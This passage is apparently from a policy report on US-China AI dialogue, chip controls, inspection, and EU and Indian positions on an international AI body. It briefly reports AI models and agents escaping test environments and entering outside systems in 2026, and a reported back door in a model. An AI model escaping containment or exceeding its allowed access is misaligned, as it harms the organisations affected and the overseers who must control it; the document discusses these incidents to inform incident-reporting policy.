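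Each side also thinks the other is negotiating out of weakness. Bessent believes the Chinese are talking because America leads. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. A government that expects the other's position to worsen has a reason to wait for better terms.

### Chip controls

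On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The presidents met anyway, so chip controls evidently do not prevent talks.

American export controls would be a much bigger problem for a treaty that relied on counting chips. An honest Chinese registry would have to include smuggled chips, which may number in the hundreds of thousands. American officials could use it to work out how the chips got past the controls and which dealers to prosecute. China would have little reason to hand over such a list unless the inspectorate withheld serial numbers from other governments, or the United States promised to ignore past smuggling. Either concession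 would anger the many members of Congress who want stricter enforcement.

Washington could offer to relax its export controls in return for disclosure. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the controls out of the talks altogether, and so would McGuire, who otherwise wants the talks to cover much more. The offer may also be worth less than Americans assume. The United States already licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, but Bessent says China has ordered very few. Lee reports that Chinese AI companies want the chips, while the hawks will tolerate them only for a short time, until Chinese chips can replace them. If the hawks prevail, Washington will gain little by offering more licences. Bargaining would be difficult because China would still object to the controls on principle while declining much of what they allow.

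### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common, but American developers' terms of service forbid using it to build competing products. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, which came surprisingly close to the best American models, officials in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had got that close through distillation. Bessent suggested sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in an advisory on what they called "industrial-scale" distillation.

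People who know the industry disagree about how much the copying matters. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The answer affects how much Washington would give up by joining a transparency treaty. If Chinese developers depend on American outputs, Washington can protect its lead by releasing and disclosing less, and every test result it shares weakens that protection. If they are mostly catching up through their own research, Washington has less to lose by being open.

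The dispute also affects who can test the most capable models. Anthropic let more than a hundred organisations use its Mythos model to find weaknesses in their own systems, but none of them was Chinese, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, thinks Washington should at least consider bringing China under some shared protection for defensive uses, but he calls access for China "politically radioactive" in the United States. Chinese officials would therefore have to accept American claims about these models without examining the models themselves, which is roughly what American officials say they will not do with China.

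### Military secrecy and inspectors

The United States and China hold their AI dialogue within trade consultations led by the US Treasury and its Chinese counterparts. These officials have no authority over the armed forces, so they can't promise to describe a targeting system or let anyone into a command centre. The two armed forces separately want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but neither government has said that it will cover AI.

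Both armed forces can endorse human control without changing much. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each target. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. A weapon would have to be impossible to switch off, for example. Bessent's looser formula, about launching major operations, is probably compatible with everything either country now has in service.

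Distrust of inspectors predates AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found no such ingredients. The United States refused to apologise. Chinese officials can still cite the case against proposals for inspections based on foreign intelligence. In the 1996 negotiations on the nuclear test ban, China fought to make such inspections hard to order, and the final text requires 30 votes on a council of 51 to approve one.

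The United States has also limited inspections on its own territory. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. An AI treaty with similar exceptions would suit both governments, but neither could rely on it for information about the military systems it most wanted to understand.

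Suspicion has now spread to AI software. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. This distrust will make it harder to find a monitoring device that both governments would allow into their data centres.

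### Where to talk

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. China is much more open to UN processes than the United States. Xiao observes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, so neither would be a good place for the two countries to meet. But when Beijing wanted something from Washington, it agreed to a bilateral dialogue, which China's foreign ministry called an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). The choice of forum is therefore probably the easiest of these obstacles to get around, at least for the two governments.

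Attaching AI to the trade talks has made the AI dialogue depend on relations between the two countries, which can worsen for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2024, for example, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, and a new arms sale could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way.

### What both might accept

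The most promising agreements ask neither country to stop doing anything.

| Possible step | American interest | Chinese interest | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious incidents | No limit on development | Warning of faults in models it cannot examine | A threshold, staff and a duty to answer |
| Exchange of testing methods | Spreads American practice | Shows how Americans judge danger | Rules to protect secrets; experts on both sides |
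| Action against criminals' and terrorists' use of AI | Bessent's stated aim in May | Builds on joint work against online fraud | An agreed list of dangerous uses |
| Human involvement in major operations | Already policy, by Bessent's account | Fits Xi's language on human control | A joint text with definitions |

The incident channel is furthest along, though the governments have not said which events would require a message, who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for deciding which incidents to report. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war, without inspectors to check compliance. An AI version might begin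 with a narrow duty, such as reporting any model that leaves its test environment and enters a computer system in the other country. American companies' models got into outside organisations' systems several times in 2026, so such a duty would already have had some use.

A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Xiao worries about a similar moment with AI, when a faulty system does something that looks like an attack and the other side has little time to decide whether it is one. In that situation, engineers who already knew each other would be more useful than a hotline.

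Specialists disagree about how far to go beyond this. Triolo hopes for agreed red lines on AI-enabled hacking and on autonomous military escalation, and Xiao would explore voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines are too much to hope for soon. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each side describes its tests and safeguards and adopts whatever it finds useful from the other, without making its own restraint depend on the other's. Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which required no concession from either president because both already opposed letting a machine decide to use them.

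Parallel action is easy to start but limited in what it can achieve. Neither government will give up something it values just because the other presents a good case. But the exchange could produce the definitions that a stricter agreement would need, and specialists who could recognise a misleading declaration. An obvious first step towards transparency on AI use would be for each government to write down what it means by a "major" military operation and which officer must approve one. This would not reveal how any weapon performs. It would be the first declaration about AI use that either government had made to the other, and a refusal to write it would show how little the Shenzhen understanding contained.

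### Would it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Two past crises give this some support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow within eight months and a partial ban on nuclear tests soon afterwards. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions within five months, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help.

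A scare may be enough to prompt smaller steps. Lee thinks Mythos, which had harmed nobody, helped push the two governments towards talks on AI in May. The 2026 break-ins by models under test also came before the incident channel. But neither scare produced a binding rule, and officials had been planning talks on AI before most of the break-ins became public.

The Covid-19 pandemic, a worldwide crisis that involved both countries, fits the theory poorly. The United States and China blamed each other for it, and China restricted international investigators' access to early data. WHO members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, when the United States was already leaving the organisation. An AI disaster that started in one country's laboratory could easily divide them in the same way, because the country responsible would have reason to hide evidence and the other might suspect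 an attack.

Negotiations after Chernobyl went better partly because the IAEA had already issued guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance, which negotiators could turn into treaty text in weeks. The Soviet Union, embarrassed by its early silence, also had a reason to show that it would report any future accident. Nobody could create an AI inspection system from nothing in five months, because the secure chips and trusted data centres it needs don't yet exist. A crisis might make Washington and Beijing willing to sign an agreement, but somebody would need to have written and tested it beforehand.

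## What do the European Union and India want from an international body?

The European Union and India could do some of that preparation, since neither leads in building frontier models and both want a say in international rules, though for different reasons. The EU already regulates the companies that make these models and would like other governments to do something similar. India wants affordable computing power and distrusts rules that might keep poorer countries permanently behind.

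### From a dialogue to a possible institution

At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, the EU did not ask for a new body or a treaty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU and its member states, and the EU's diplomatic service published his statement as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026). He wanted the UN's scientific panel to work free of outside pressure so that governments would have a shared factual basis for their decisions. He also warned against a "race to the bottom" and said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of sharing information in time.

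By September, EU leaders wanted more. On the 16th, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)). Within a week she had signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal to explore a new institution. António Costa, who chairs meetings of the EU's national leaders, told the General Assembly that the UN should have a "central role" in setting global standards (The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026)). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026)).

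This is not yet a common European position. Viola spoke for 27 governments, whereas von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and only eight member states signed beside her. France, home of Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, did not sign. The Commission's aims are also in tension. In late November an EU envoy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Catching up would be easier if those two countries slowed down, so American officials can dismiss the call for pacing as self-interest, even if the worry about safety is sincere.

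### What access to the European market buys

The EU has less than a tenth of the compute in the world's largest AI machines but about 18% of the world economy. Because AI companies want to sell there, the EU can use its AI Act to regulate models that they train elsewhere. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The imaginary model with 500 billion weights would exceed that threshold, at 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

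Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, EU officials have a stronger right to examine an American model than American officials have under their own voluntary framework.

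Losing the European market is probably a bigger threat to a developer than the fine. A developer that earns €50 billion a year, €10 billion of it in the EU, could be fined at most €1.5 billion, but leaving the market would cost it €10 billion every year. A company in that position would accept a lot of testing to stay.

Companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow a European rule everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Apple, for example, changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide after the EU required a common one. But software is easier to vary by region. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in Europe, and Meta held back a new model there, both citing European rules. Europeans went without the products and had no influence over how people used them elsewhere.

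The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen has pointed to AI agents that escaped their environments during the summer, and several of those incidents happened in companies' own tests. The Commission's powers may therefore begin too late to cover some of the events that worry it most. Uuk adds that the Commission faces criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

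### What do the rules cost?

Europeans have argued about the cost of the AI Act since before it became law. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an American-linked think tank, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose own cost figures the think tank had used, objected that the 17% overhead behind the estimate applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. They said a company already doing much of that work would spend much less.

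In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the AI Act, and the EU later delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Civil society groups thought this gave up protections to please industry. The rules for general-purpose AI remained mostly intact, but the dispute makes the Act harder to promote abroad, because Indian or American officials who think it too expensive can quote European executives.

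### Twenty-seven armies

The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. The EU could join the civilian part of an AI treaty, as it did with the Council of Europe's convention, but it could not promise to declare how the French army or the German intelligence service uses AI. Each government would have to sign for itself. A common EU position on military AI would need unanimity, so any one government could block it, and France would resist disclosing anything close to its nuclear forces.

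Nuclear inspection offers a partial solution. The EU's Euratom inspectors have checked civilian nuclear material since around 1960, and the IAEA works jointly with them to avoid duplicating work. The Commission would presumably want a similar role in checking European data centres. The United States and China might reasonably question whether the EU should inspect itself. The joint arrangement would also still not cover the armed forces.

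### Europe's chips come from elsewhere

The EU depends on American designers for the chips in those data centres, which explains much of its interest in Pax Silica. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission took part on the understanding that an EU-US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed European access to advanced chips, and it planned to seek confirmation that no export restrictions would apply. The Commission also noted that joining left the EU free to regulate.

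Member states' ambassadors approved the plan for the EU to join Pax Silica on 3 June 2026 without discussion (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026)). Nine days later, the United States issued its export order against Anthropic's models. A Dutch minister, Aerdts (2026), later confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision in which Europe had no say. Users everywhere else had lost access too. The Commission still signed the declaration on 25 June (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)).

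Critics in Europe objected to both the partner and the procedure. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, France had called the pact colonisation, and the Commission had presented a plan to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers only a fortnight earlier. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) complains that the European Parliament held no debate and nobody published an impact assessment. Defenders can reply that Europe needs chips now and cannot make its own equivalents for years. But a government that needs an American guarantee of supply will hesitate to lead a body that Washington opposes.

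### India puts development first

India tried to set its own agenda by hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration has seven pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". It attaches at least one initiative to each pillar and describes all seven initiatives as voluntary. The text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026) does not mention military use, inspections or frontier models.

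That probably explains the number of endorsements. The embassy lists 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91 endorsers. The September appeal had about a quarter as many supporters, but they called for mandatory testing.

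India's policy at home is similarly light. Its national AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. They would rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and a safety institute. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents that encourages people to report without fear of punishment. Minister Kirti Vardhan Singh presented the guidelines in Geneva as part of a philosophy of "AI for all" and called for human oversight and respect for human rights, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shaping an AI future that is safe* (2026).

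India has been wary of giving UN experts too much freedom. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, its ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), asked the panel to keep strictly to its mandate, give development as much attention as risk, and avoid "policy prescription". Viola also praised the panel's independence, but he was worried about pressure on the scientists, while Parvathaneni seemed at least as worried about what they might recommend.

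Computing power is a large part of the development argument. At the summit, India presented its shared pool of 38,000 AI chips as a model of affordable access, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. The pool equals about 0.2% of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 20.2 million advanced chips. Money is not the only constraint. The government spent only ₹3.79 billion (19%) of the ₹20 billion it had set aside for AI in the year to March 2026, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in the Indian foreign-affairs magazine *India's World*.

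### Inside Pax Silica, outside WAICO

India belongs to Pax Silica and signed its San Francisco Declaration, which the EU did not sign. The list of 37 WAICO members in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Pakistan but neither India nor any EU country. India's World notes that India sent officials to the Shanghai conference where WAICO began, and attributes India's absence from WAICO to strained relations with China and fear of Chinese influence over critical technology.

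This doesn't align India with the United States. Many Indian companies use Chinese models with published weights because the models are cheap. In September the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" at the UN (Prokerala, *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*, 2026). He had asked for greater inclusion of the Global South the same week other leaders issued their appeal (Outlook India, *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*, 2026). China will chair the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2027 (朱, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026) and could use the position to press India to work with WAICO.

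### The memory of the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by disarming. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

A limit on training, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft, could repeat the pattern even though it would apply to everyone equally. If all 38,000 chips in India's pool were as fast as an H100 and worked together at 40% of full speed, they would reach that limit in about 18 hours. India would have to stop there, while American and Chinese companies kept the larger models they had already trained.

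But India's record on inspection is more mixed than its objections to the nuclear treaty suggest. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same rules for all members, declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent and had destroyed it by 2009. In a deal with the United States, it agreed to put 14 of its 22 nuclear reactors under IAEA safeguards but kept its military plants closed to inspectors. In 2008 it gained the right to buy nuclear fuel and technology abroad. India has also joined several export-control groups that most developing countries do not belong to. Its grievance over the nuclear treaty may well shape how its diplomats read an AI treaty, but India has accepted equal rules, and even unequal ones when it got enough in return.

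### The four powers, issue by issue

| Issue | United States | China | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Groups that it leads | Any state; a UN role alongside WAICO | UN at the centre, with companies and civil society | Wide, with more weight for developing countries |
| Disclosure | Mostly voluntary, to its own officials | Compulsory filings to its own regulators | Compulsory for companies selling in the EU; quick sharing of incidents | Voluntary; a national incident database |
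| Inspection | No official plan for foreign inspectors | Not among WAICO's functions | Commission can examine models on its market; it signed an appeal that mentions verification | No clear position on AI |
| Military use | Human judgement, on its own definition | Human control; a ban on a narrow class of weapons | Left to member states | Human oversight, international law and sovereignty |
| Access to technology | For trusted partners | Opposes chip controls; offers training and open models | Secure chip supplies and its own data centres | Affordable compute and its own models |

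Who agrees with whom depends on the issue. India is close to the United States on voluntary rules but closer to China on who should take part. The EU and China both want a UN role, but they disagree about how much companies and citizens should be involved. None of the four has offered to admit foreign inspectors. The European Commission has come nearest, but it has signed only an appeal to explore the idea.

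India's position on military use is the hardest to determine. It told the Security Council in November 2026 that human oversight, international law and national sovereignty must remain central, according to News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026). But in 2023 it was one of four countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, preferring to keep the subject in a smaller forum in Geneva that works by consensus. A country with two nuclear-armed neighbours is unlikely to describe its targeting systems unless both do the same.

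### What could they trade?

Incident reports would be the easiest information for the EU and India to exchange. The AI Act already requires them from the largest developers, and India would collect them too under its guidelines. Each side could pass on a short technical summary without naming the company. India would learn about faults in models that its ministries buy, and the EU would hear from one of the largest groups of AI users in the world.

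The EU could also offer India computing time in return for declarations about public uses of AI. It plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five per cent of one site would be 5,000 chips, which would add about 13% to India's shared pool. India would publish the purpose, scale and human oversight of systems that affect large numbers of people, such as those that check welfare claims. The cost to Europe would be moderate, but the chips would probably be American, and the American government might attach conditions to their use by others. Indian officials may also see little reason to accept reporting duties for so small a gain when they could buy the same chips with the rest of their budget.

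The EU could also accept test results from India's safety institute. Indian developers could then enter the European market without paying for the same tests twice, and Indian officials would help decide what a good test is. This comes closer to giving India and its partners the role in decisions that they say they lack. Malaysia's foreign minister complained in September that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions (Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026)). The EU would have to let Indian testers disagree with its own.

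A larger bargain would copy the nuclear deal of 2008. India would open a list of civilian data centres to inspectors in return for assured supplies of chips. Europe can't guarantee those supplies alone, because it needs the same guarantee from Washington.

### Could middle powers begin without Washington or Beijing?

A coalition could influence American companies if its members accounted for enough of their sales. Suppose the EU bars any company that releases a new model anywhere before completing three months of tests. If the developer in the earlier example, with €50 billion in annual revenue, sold nothing while it waited, the delay would cost it a quarter of that revenue, or €12.5 billion. Leaving the EU would cost €10 billion, so it would leave. If Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, India and others joined the rule and the group supplied 40% of the developer's revenue, leaving would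 cost €20 billion, so it would wait.

The assumption overstates lost sales, because customers would keep paying for the older model. If the delay cost only half as much, €6.25 billion, the EU could impose the rule alone. A large coalition would still be safer, because no member could be sure how much leverage its own market provides. India would add many users but relatively little revenue.

But governments might not leave the choice to companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American firms. The coalition could retaliate to some extent, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and South Korea makes much of the fast memory. But the most advanced machines from ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, use a light source from San Diego, so restricting each other's supplies would quickly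 hurt both sides. China's published models are another gap, since Europeans can download them.

Norway has previously helped start a treaty without the great powers. It hosted the final negotiations of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. The ban worked fairly well for decades because its members had mines of their own to destroy. In 2025 Finland, one of the two countries behind the September appeal, decided to leave the ban, as did Poland and the three Baltic states, because Russia had never joined and was at war nearby.

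A ban on large training runs would achieve little without the United States and China. But middle powers use AI in tax offices, police forces and hospitals, and they could start declaring those uses to one another immediately. A treaty limited to civilian uses would also avoid the problem Finland had with the landmine treaty, because publishing how it checks benefit claims does not make a country easier to invade. The treaty would not cover military uses, but it could produce working declaration forms, trained staff and some experience of what governments omit.

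Negotiations could begin during Britain's G20 presidency, which follows the American one, or at the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. India is seeking a Security Council seat for 2028 and 2029 with AI as one of its priorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UNSC Election 2028-29* (2026). If Burnham is serious, then before anyone drafts a reporting duty he could ask Jaishankar, whose country also stayed out of the September appeal, what the duty would have to include and what India would want in exchange.
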